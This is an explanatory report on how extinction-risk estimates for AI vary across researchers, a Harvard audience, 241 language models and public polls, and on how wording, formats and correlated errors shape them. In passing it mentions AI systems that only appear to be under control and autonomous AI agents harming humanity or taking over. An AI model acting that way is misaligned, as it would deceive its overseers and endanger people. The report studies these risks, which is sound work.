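The publicity probably strengthened the audience's self-selection. Harvard (2026) advertised the talk under the book's full title, including the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and opened its announcement with a warning that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction".

Another question in the same poll gives some idea of how unusual the audience was. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact words of a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders. Before the talk, 93% agreed. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. Two years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference. The audience was also atypical of Harvard in other ways, since only four of the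 89 were undergraduates and about half worked outside academia.

Kestin and Soares also added a sentence to the researchers' question, telling people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes every answer a conditional forecast. Soares's own warning is also conditional. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report on the evening in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI and complained that people misread his book as saying "that we're doomed", when its title starts with "If". A listener who agreed with him could put the risk at 90% if nobody intervenes but much lower overall because she expects governments to step in, and the poll would record only the 90%.

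Social pressure is mainly a problem for the second round of answers. People who have just heard an hour of discussion about extinction may feel they should give a high number, and anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. The poll's two authors were also the speaker and the moderator, so neither was a detached judge of whether the event had worked. The answers from before the event are better for comparison with the researchers, who had heard no talk.

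### 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question, word for word. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. This cost about $35 in total.

The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered only once, so the models look slightly more alike than they are. Kauk's figures on how much a model's answers varied between runs suggest that single answers would be about a quarter more spread out, but the researchers' answers would still vary about four times as much.

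The many answers close to 10% would deserve the weight of 241 votes for that figure only if the models had reached them separately.

### Why 241 answers are not 241 judgments

The argument for trusting a crowd's estimate is that individual errors cancel out. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the classic example, in which Francis Galton collected 784 farmers' guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median was more accurate than their individual guesses. Some farmers guessed too high and others too low. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives the two usual conditions for this: the errors must not be positively correlated, and the crowd as a whole must not lean in one direction. Asking more farmers would not have helped if they had all read the same wrong figure beforehand.

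There is a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of a crowd. If N people or models answer, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, their average is about as good as that of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. When ρ is 0, thirty answers are worth thirty. When ρ is 1, they are worth one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the errors of 15 small models on questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 1.7.

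The correlation can be higher still for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found highly correlated forecasts among newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from the others, so including it improved a combined forecast more than its own accuracy would suggest.

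Nobody can measure the correlation of errors about human extinction, because nobody knows the right answer. If it were 0.77, Kauk's 241 models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent judgments. By the same formula, correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would make the 1,321 researchers equivalent to between three and ten independent judgments, so the size of a survey can greatly overstate how much evidence it provides.

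People's errors become more alike when they see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in groups of twelve estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. Students who learned the others' guesses gave more similar estimates and grew more confident, but the groups' estimates didn't become significantly more accurate.

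Something similar can happen with language models even without contact between them, because they learn from much of the same text. That text probably includes published estimates of AI risk, and 18% of the explanations Kauk collected mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. A model that had only learned the results of the 2023 survey might well give an answer near 10%. The way developers train models to behave acceptably may narrow the range of answers further. Kauk therefore thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and adds that a model's output is not a belief.

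Newer models' estimates are closer together, but no higher on average. The models could be converging on the truth or on a shared mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best of them scored over 90% alone.

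### More expensive models give higher estimates

In Kauk's results, a typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (the pieces of text a customer sends) to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so one reading is that models give higher estimates as they improve, and that these estimates perhaps reflect some information about the models' own abilities.

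The evidence for that reading is weak. Newer models also tend to be more capable, but release date had no clear effect on the estimate. More reasoning had no clear effect either, though it raised the upper end of the range that models gave. Expensive models may have learned more from the writing of AI safety researchers, who tend to give high estimates. Kauk's analysis allowed for average differences between developers, but a company may also train its flagship model differently from its cheap ones. A better test would replace price with measured ability and use models that had never seen the published estimates, as Kauk suggests. The rise from 7% to 13% is also small compared with the disagreement among researchers.

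Kauk also used only one prompt, in English, and a different question can produce quite different numbers. In the *AI Roundtable Poll*, which the AI company Opper ran on five models, GPT-5's answer for the probability of an existential catastrophe was 26–50%, while another model's answer was 1–10%.

### The three medians

| | AI researchers, October 2023 | Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | Language models, November 2026 |
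|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,321 | 89 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 40–60% range | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5%, from midpoints | 10.2% |
| Added to the question | Nothing | Companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Four possible causes, with examples |
| Answer format | Any percentage | One of seven ranges | A number from 0 to 1, with a 90% interval |

The added assumption can explain only part of the gap between the audience and the researchers. Suppose a researcher agreed with the audience that the risk is 50% if companies proceed largely unimpeded. To reach 5% overall, she would have to put the chance of that happening at 10% or less, even if she saw no danger otherwise. A typical researcher in 2023 would probably have put it much higher.

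The ranges may also have raised the audience's answers. The middle option was 40–60%, and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. Anyone who thought the risk was below 5% had only one option, whether they meant 4% or one in a million. The researchers filled in an empty box instead of choosing from ranges.

Kauk kept the researchers' sentence intact, but the prompt also asked for the most likely cause and described four candidates, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that only appear to be under control. These descriptions may have raised the models' estimates, as the story in the control question may have raised the researchers'. Running the prompt again without the list would show how much the list affected the models' estimates. Whether those estimates are higher than the researchers' depends on which average is used. The models' median is twice as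 high, but their mean is lower because hardly any model gave the very high answers that some researchers did.

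## Members of the public asked for a probability, in percentages and in odds

The few pollsters who have asked the public for a probability of human extinction got typical answers ranging from 15% to 1 in 30 million. Both extremes came from people on the same survey website, and much of the gap comes from the format they had to answer in.

### Four figures from one American poll

On 2 and 3 June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to fill in questionnaires. Before starting, they knew only that the survey was about "current attitudes", so people with strong feelings about AI had no special reason to take part. Rethink Priorities used the answers of 2,407 people who passed its attention checks and adjusted the results to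 match the adult population on age, income, education, party and several other characteristics.

The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. But the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An accurate summary could therefore put Americans' estimate of the risk at 1% or 26%, depending on whether it used the most common answer or the mean.

One set of answers can produce all four figures if many of them are close to zero and the rest stretch far up the scale. Here are a hundred invented people whose answers match the poll:

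| Answer | People | Answer × people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 14 | 70 |
| 15% | 8 | 120 |
| 30% | 17 | 510 |
| 50% | 12 | 600 |
| 80% | 16 | 1,280 |
| Total | 100 | 2,600 |

The most common answer is 1%, given by only a fifth of the group. The median is 15%, because the 50th and 51st answers in ascending order are both 15%, though only eight people gave that answer. The 100 answers add up to 2,600, so the mean is 26%, and nearly three-quarters of that total comes from the 28 people who answered 50% or 80%.

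Some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, but the survey records their answer as a very high estimate. Leaving out all twelve people at 50% in the table would lower the median from 15% to 5%, but the mean only from 26% to about 23%. A sizeable group of people who answer this way can therefore distort the median more than the mean.

If their answers are taken at face value, Americans in this poll were more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median was 5% for a broader outcome with no deadline. But Rethink Priorities warned that people who give a probability may not fully understand what it implies, and its previous poll supports the warning. In April 2023 it asked about the same danger on a scale of words, and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Two months later, half of them put the chance at 15% or more. Unless opinion had shifted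 a great deal in between, at least one American in six would have given both answers. A shift that large is unlikely, because worry about AI hardly changed between the two polls.

People whose jobs involve AI policy can talk this way too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant a 0% chance, she replied that it wasn't zero, but maybe 15%, which is high for an optimistic estimate of a disaster.

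### Much lower figures from Britain and America

Three months before the Rethink Priorities poll, the research company Public First asked 2,000 British adults about the chance that advanced AI could cause extinction in the next hundred years. About half put it below 1 in 100, and 21% put it at 10% or more (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*).

The company also polled 2,052 Americans, and again about half put the chance below 1 in 100. The American edition of *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19% put it at 10% or more. It also describes that share as "just over a quarter", so either the number or the description must be wrong.

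The median American's estimate was therefore about 1% in March 2023 and 15% in June. Public First's question covered a longer period, which should have raised its answers. One possible reason for the difference is the statement on extinction risk that the Harvard poll later reused. It came out at the end of May and was in the news when Rethink Priorities ran its poll, which also asked people whether they agreed with it. Anyone who read the statement before giving an estimate had just learned that prominent people took the danger seriously. The two organisations also recruited respondents differently. The results don't show how much each factor mattered, but such a large change in three months is a good reason not to quote either figure as what Americans believe.

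PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, says Public First found that people in the UK see a 9% chance of extinction from AI. If that figure comes from the March 2023 poll, it can't be the median, because about half of the answers were below 1%. It may be the mean, which a minority of very high answers could easily have raised to 9%.

Another British figure of 9%, from Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), is the share of 1,452 adults who named AI among the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. More named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). As in the UCL survey of AI researchers, respondents did not have to say how likely any of these threats was.

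The polling company YouGov had earlier shown people in Britain a list of possible causes that included AI, and 17% chose it. That is nearly twice the share who named it unprompted, even though YouGov's respondents seem to have picked fewer causes each. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but be afraid of looking silly. Dietterich's worry about prompting therefore applies to every poll that asks for the probability of extinction from AI.

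### The same people, asked again in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 forecasting contest and surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. It recruited the graduates through Prolific. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that they came mostly from the UK and the US.

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time asking for answers in the form "1 in X". It also gave them a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

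| By 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |

Expressed as odds, the estimate for AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. On the new figures, an average person is a hundred times more likely to die by lightning than humanity is to die out because of AI this century.

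The difference would change almost any decision that depended on it. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads in two hours.

AI's share of the total risk, by contrast, hardly changed. It was two-fifths in percentages (2% out of 5%) and half in odds, since 1 in 30 million is half of 1 in 15 million. These shares are rough, because the two medians may come from different people. Still, the graduates seem to have been fairly consistent about how AI compares with other dangers, despite having almost no idea how large any of those dangers is.

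### What might have caused the drop

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show which of them lowered the estimates. Separating them would take four groups of people, and the institute has published medians for only two of the four combinations:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | ? |
| "1 in X" | ? | 1 in 30 million |

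The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken a list of improbable events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

The switch to odds could well have lowered the answers by itself. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as a candidate winning an election, and odds used for very unlikely ones, such as a ticket winning the lottery. Tiny probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages. For example, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of ways to present numbers, suggests that frequencies may be more useful for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

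Odds can also feel more alarming than the same probability in another form. In *"1-in-X" bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) ran five experiments in which 975 people read about the risk of catching diseases on imaginary trips. Some read that the risk of malaria in Kenya was 1 in 13, and others read the equivalent, 7 in 91. Those given the "1 in 13" form tended to judge the danger higher. If 1 in 1,000 likewise feels bigger than 0.1%, a person who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" will choose a lower probability in odds than in percentages.

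That would push the graduates' answers in the right direction, but the bias is too modest to explain a drop from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million. The effect was clearest when people rated the danger in words. Participants answered with numbers in four of the five experiments, and only one of those four found a statistically significant difference. Sirota and colleagues also tested how people read odds, whereas the graduates had to come up with them.

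Rounding may have had a larger effect. Most people answer in whole percentages, so the lowest answer short of "impossible" is 1%. Odds have no such floor, so a person who had rounded up to 1% could answer 1 in 30 million without changing their mind. But AI Impacts' objection about the researchers applies here too, since at least half of the graduates had answered 2% or more. They may have picked a percentage that sounded small, much as Khan seems to have done.

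Answers of 50% that meant "no idea" could also have raised the first median. In odds, 50% is 1 in 2, which the list of examples gave as the chance of a coin landing tails. This comparison may have made some people realise how strong a claim they were making. That could explain why they moved away from 50%, but not why the typical answer was so far below 1%.

The examples probably affected people's answers a great deal. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. He wasn't sure whether they had a poor grasp of small probabilities or only meant that the risk was very low. For anyone answering like this, the estimate depends on where the institute ended its list.

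Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. This was a single case, and he said he didn't know whether examples improve people's answers on average.

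A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. One group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency) and answer in percentages. Another would see fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6), and answer in odds. Only the first group should give tiny estimates if the examples are responsible, and only the second should if the format is.

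### Whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better guide

The graduates' original survey also asked when humanity would die out, and Williams reports a median answer of the year 2500. That fits a 5% risk of extinction by 2100 much better than a 1 in 15 million risk. If the risk stayed at the 5% level, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about a thousand years. At the 1 in 15 million level, it would have an even chance of surviving for another 800 million years. The lower risk would have to become about two million times higher after 2100 to make extinction by 2500 as likely as not.

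This is weak support for the percentages, because the graduates' other answers don't fit together either. Their median estimate for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in under 70 years, so humanity could last until 2500 only if births fell sharply. Williams calls the estimate too pessimistic. The institute didn't ask the graduates for their reasons. Some may have pictured a particular disaster and given a date for it, without considering whether humanity was likely to survive until then.

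A more general argument against very small numbers comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They were writing about scientific calculations, such as those of the risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the world. A calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so a full estimate has to allow for mistakes:

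overall risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a woman has an argument that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is only 1 in 30 million. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, she would put the risk at 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times her original figure. To keep her total close to 1 in 30 million, she would have to put the chance of a flaw at no more than about 1 in 300,000, which is comparable to her chance of dying by lightning.

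Few of the graduates can have had an argument that good, so 1 in 30 million is hard to defend as a considered estimate. But the woman's corrected figure of about 1 in 100,000 is still 2,000 times lower than 2%. Ord and colleagues give a reason to distrust extremely small numbers, but that isn't enough to show the percentages were right.

There is also reason to think that 2% is too high. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, describes a known problem with unlikely events. People mostly treat their probability as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. A survey question about extinction may have this effect on people who had never considered the subject. A reader of the post argued that people are much more likely to overstate such probabilities than to understate them, and will often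 say 0.001% when their real estimate is 0.000001%.

### Whether experts would change their answers too

In percentages, the graduates' typical answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts in the contest. Karger said the graduates' answers should make people more cautious about the professionals' numbers, because the graduates had started with similar estimates and then lowered them enormously.

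Even a far weaker effect on experts would matter. If odds and examples lowered the AI researchers' median of 5% by a factor of a thousand, it would become 1 in 20,000. Campaigners and journalists who quote the 5% figure as a reason to take the danger seriously would find it much harder to make that case with 1 in 20,000.

One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected the format to affect contest participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on extinction and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Critics accepted that the effect would probably be smaller, but replied that the public's estimates had dropped by a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller effect could be enormous.

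The employee's argument is most convincing for people who work on AI risk. Someone who has spent years arguing that the chance of disaster is 1 in 5 will presumably give the same answer whether asked for a percentage or for odds. The argument is less convincing for the typical AI researcher. Researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought little about the subject may have had no firmer basis for their 5% than the graduates had for their 2%.

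As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the new format on superforecasters or experts, according to Karger. It was working more broadly on how to ask about very unlikely events. Morris describes a plan to give people a comparison, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and ask only whether their estimate is higher or lower. The institute also wanted to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. A reader suggested that people first choose a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would remove the examples and any influence they have on the answers.

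Researchers can test these methods on rare events with known frequencies. Karger gave deaths from lightning and falling fridges as examples, and said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A method that produces accurate answers about such deaths might still fail for human extinction, which has no past cases to count. Karger hopes to approach this harder problem in steps, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a person fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the risk.

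## US opinion polls of September 2026

In September 2026 several pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end humanity, or offered a choice of phrases such as "moderate risk", instead of asking for a probability. They polled within a few weeks of one another, so differences between their results probably reflect wording more than changes in opinion.

### The questions

Public First, whose 2023 polls asked for probabilities, polled Americans online for the news site Politico about how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the details. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival. YouGov repeated a question it has used since 2023, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers.

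Two other polls covered lesser harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll about whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7%, no answer 15% |
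| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| YouGov | September | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | Concerned: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
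| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |

The Reuters/Ipsos and CBS polls both produced a figure of 73% by coincidence. The Reuters/Ipsos figure includes people who want companies to do more about deepfakes or job losses, even if they don't fear for human survival. The CBS figure can also include people who don't fear extinction, because its question covers an AI system that hurts even a single person.

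### One set of answers, several headlines

The Politico poll offered four answers that admit some risk and only one that denies it. A journalist can choose how many of the four to add together:

| Answers added together | Total | What a newspaper could report |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | One American in six is almost certain |
| Almost certain, significant | 37% | Over a third see at least a significant risk |
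| Almost certain, significant, moderate | 63% | Nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| Almost certain, significant, moderate, small | 78% | Nearly four in five see some risk |
| Small, none | 22% | About one in five see little or no risk |

All five reports would be accurate. Whether there is a majority depends on how the "moderate" answers are counted, and these are the hardest to interpret. "Moderate" was the middle of five options and, like the middle range in the Harvard poll, may have attracted people who were unsure. It would be equally accurate to report that more Americans see a moderate risk or less (48%) than see a significant risk or more (37%).

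News outlets mostly reported the 63% figure, often in stronger words than the respondents had used. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes people who see at least a moderate risk as fearing it, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) goes further. But the question was about the size of the risk, and a person can call a risk moderate without fearing it. The 78% figure appears in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The title means that most Americans think the risk is real.

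Even the meaning of the 17% is unclear. Landymore reports that these people are "almost certain" that AI *could* wipe everyone out, while Sputnik reports that they think it almost certainly *will*. The difference matters because someone may be quite sure that AI could kill everyone and still think there is only a 1% chance that it will.

The other phrases are no easier to translate into numbers. In March 2023 about half of the Americans whom Public First polled put the chance of extinction from AI in the next hundred years below 1%. In September 2026 only 22% called the risk small or non-existent. Opinion may well have shifted in between, but some people might also call a chance of less than 1% "moderate" when the outcome is human extinction. Public First would have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

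### "Concerned", "threaten" and "likely"

The same person could count as worried in one poll and unworried in another without changing her mind. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity this century and considers that an outrageous risk. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. In the Politico poll, she might choose "small" because 2% is a low number, or "significant" because eight billion lives are at stake. If a pollster asked whether extinction was likely, she would say no.

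When people say how concerned they are about an outcome, their answers mix how likely it seems with how terrible it would be, as Grace and colleagues found in their survey of AI researchers. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about an earlier YouGov result, pointed out that YouGov's wording has the same problem. Almost anyone could answer "very concerned" if they considered only how terrible the end of humanity would be.

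Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" makes agreement even easier, since "could" and "potentially" each allow that no threat may ever arise. YouGov asked a stricter question, about AI actually causing the end of the human race. Only 61% of liberals told YouGov they were concerned about that, while 73% of all adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a potential threat, even though liberals worry more than conservatives. Both pollsters asked about concern, so the gap can't be due to one asking about concern and the other about likelihood. The word "threaten" probably explains a good part of it, though the pollsters also used different methods and samples.

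YouGov's polls from 2023 differ in the same direction. In August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In November, a total of 43% were concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Besides using "could" instead of "will", the August poll asked about belief rather than concern and covered only registered voters.

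In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is less than half of the 63% in the Politico poll, whose question set a lower bar than "likely", although some people may also have changed their minds over the summer. If "likely" means more than 50%, 27% is still far above what most of the earlier estimates would suggest.

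The voters' other answers give some reason to doubt that they meant it so literally. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's 25% are the people who thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about another 2% thought it likely and did name AI. About one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction therefore put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. One might expect people who really thought AI would kill their family to rank it higher, though some may have felt that no politician could do anything about it or that it was too far off to affect their vote. "Don't care" is too strong, because voters could name only two issues and may care about others.

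### The missing option

Pollsters also have to decide what to do with people who have no opinion. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the 80,000 Hours podcast that her team often offers "Not sure" as an answer because AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. On some questions, the percentage who choose it is in the high teens or low twenties.

In the Politico poll, 15% of respondents gave no answer to the question about the destruction of humanity, compared with 2% for Quinnipiac's question about survival. Excluding that 15% raises the share who see at least a moderate risk from 63% to 74% (63 ÷ 85), close to Quinnipiac's 73%. The two questions are too different for that match to prove much, but the treatment of undecided people alone can change the headline figure by eleven points.

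Interview mode may be part of the reason. Public First's respondents filled in an online form, while Quinnipiac usually has live interviewers call landlines and mobile phones, as it did for a July 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People on the phone may feel some pressure to choose an answer, and may also be reluctant to sound foolish or alarmist to a stranger.

Offering an extra answer can change a poll's result even when everyone has an opinion. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow development down. Many of those who preferred a pause to continuing would presumably have been content with a slowdown.

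### Misuse or autonomous agents

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents harming humanity on their own. Human misuse was the bigger worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion.

The 73% who are concerned about human survival therefore do not all fear an AI takeover. Only 33% of Americans chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% are concerned about survival but either worry more about human misuse or have no view on which is worse. Many of them may be thinking of an engineered virus or an AI-assisted war.

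The 33% counts only people who chose autonomous agents over misuse, so it leaves out those who worry about both but worry more about misuse. When CBS asked separately about AI models acting on their own, most Americans said they were worried. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the forced choice that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The answers show that more people put misuse first, but they don't show how much more it worries them.

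Naming AI in a question may increase the concern people report. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race and 45% were not. Concern was 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that a technology will. Yet liberals and conservatives both expressed more concern in September's question about AI than Democrats and Republicans did in the broader one. The groups and dates don't match exactly, so this is only weak evidence, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a narrower question also got higher answers than a general one.

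### Change since 2023

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best guide to change, because its wording has stayed the same. YouGov first put it to 20,810 adults in 2023, as the last of three questions. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. The later results come from YouGov (2023) and, for 2024, from MarketingProfs:

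| When | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first poll | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The fall to 36% is too big to be chance with samples of this size, so worry about extinction declined while AI was improving quickly. People may have got used to chatbots. In 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, so the people who considered themselves best informed were not the ones whose worry fell most. The overall share then began to rise again, and YouGov reported later in 2025 that more people were concerned than in March.

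Concern has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. The share of liberals who were concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Other polls show a political divide, but its size depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, though Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". The gap was wider in YouGov's poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question was about the risks of AI in general, so people could have had jobs or privacy in mind.

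President Trump may have contributed to the split. The Express Tribune notes that he treats AI as an economic priority and has dismissed warnings that it could destroy humanity. His supporters may have followed his lead. Opposition to Trump could equally have made liberals more suspicious of a technology he promotes. These explanations are guesses, because the polls record how people voted and what they think of AI, but not how they formed those views.

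Broader concern about AI has followed a different pattern from worry about extinction, which fell and then rose again. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, in the months after the launch of ChatGPT. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

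The results of a poll by Bentley University and Gallup look more like YouGov's. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults thought in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

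### The news that month

Americans answered the September polls while people in the AI industry were giving unusually stark warnings. Earlier that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. According to Sputnik, two Anthropic employees also put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Public First began its poll on 13 September, during this debate.

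About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone really believe it, while 26% thought they say so to make their products seem more powerful. This is a little surprising, since 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps people find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

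The news could therefore have raised the September figures, but broader opinion barely moved. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than in March. In October, soon after the September warnings, an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that a clear majority thought AI development was going too fast. None of these three questions was about human survival.

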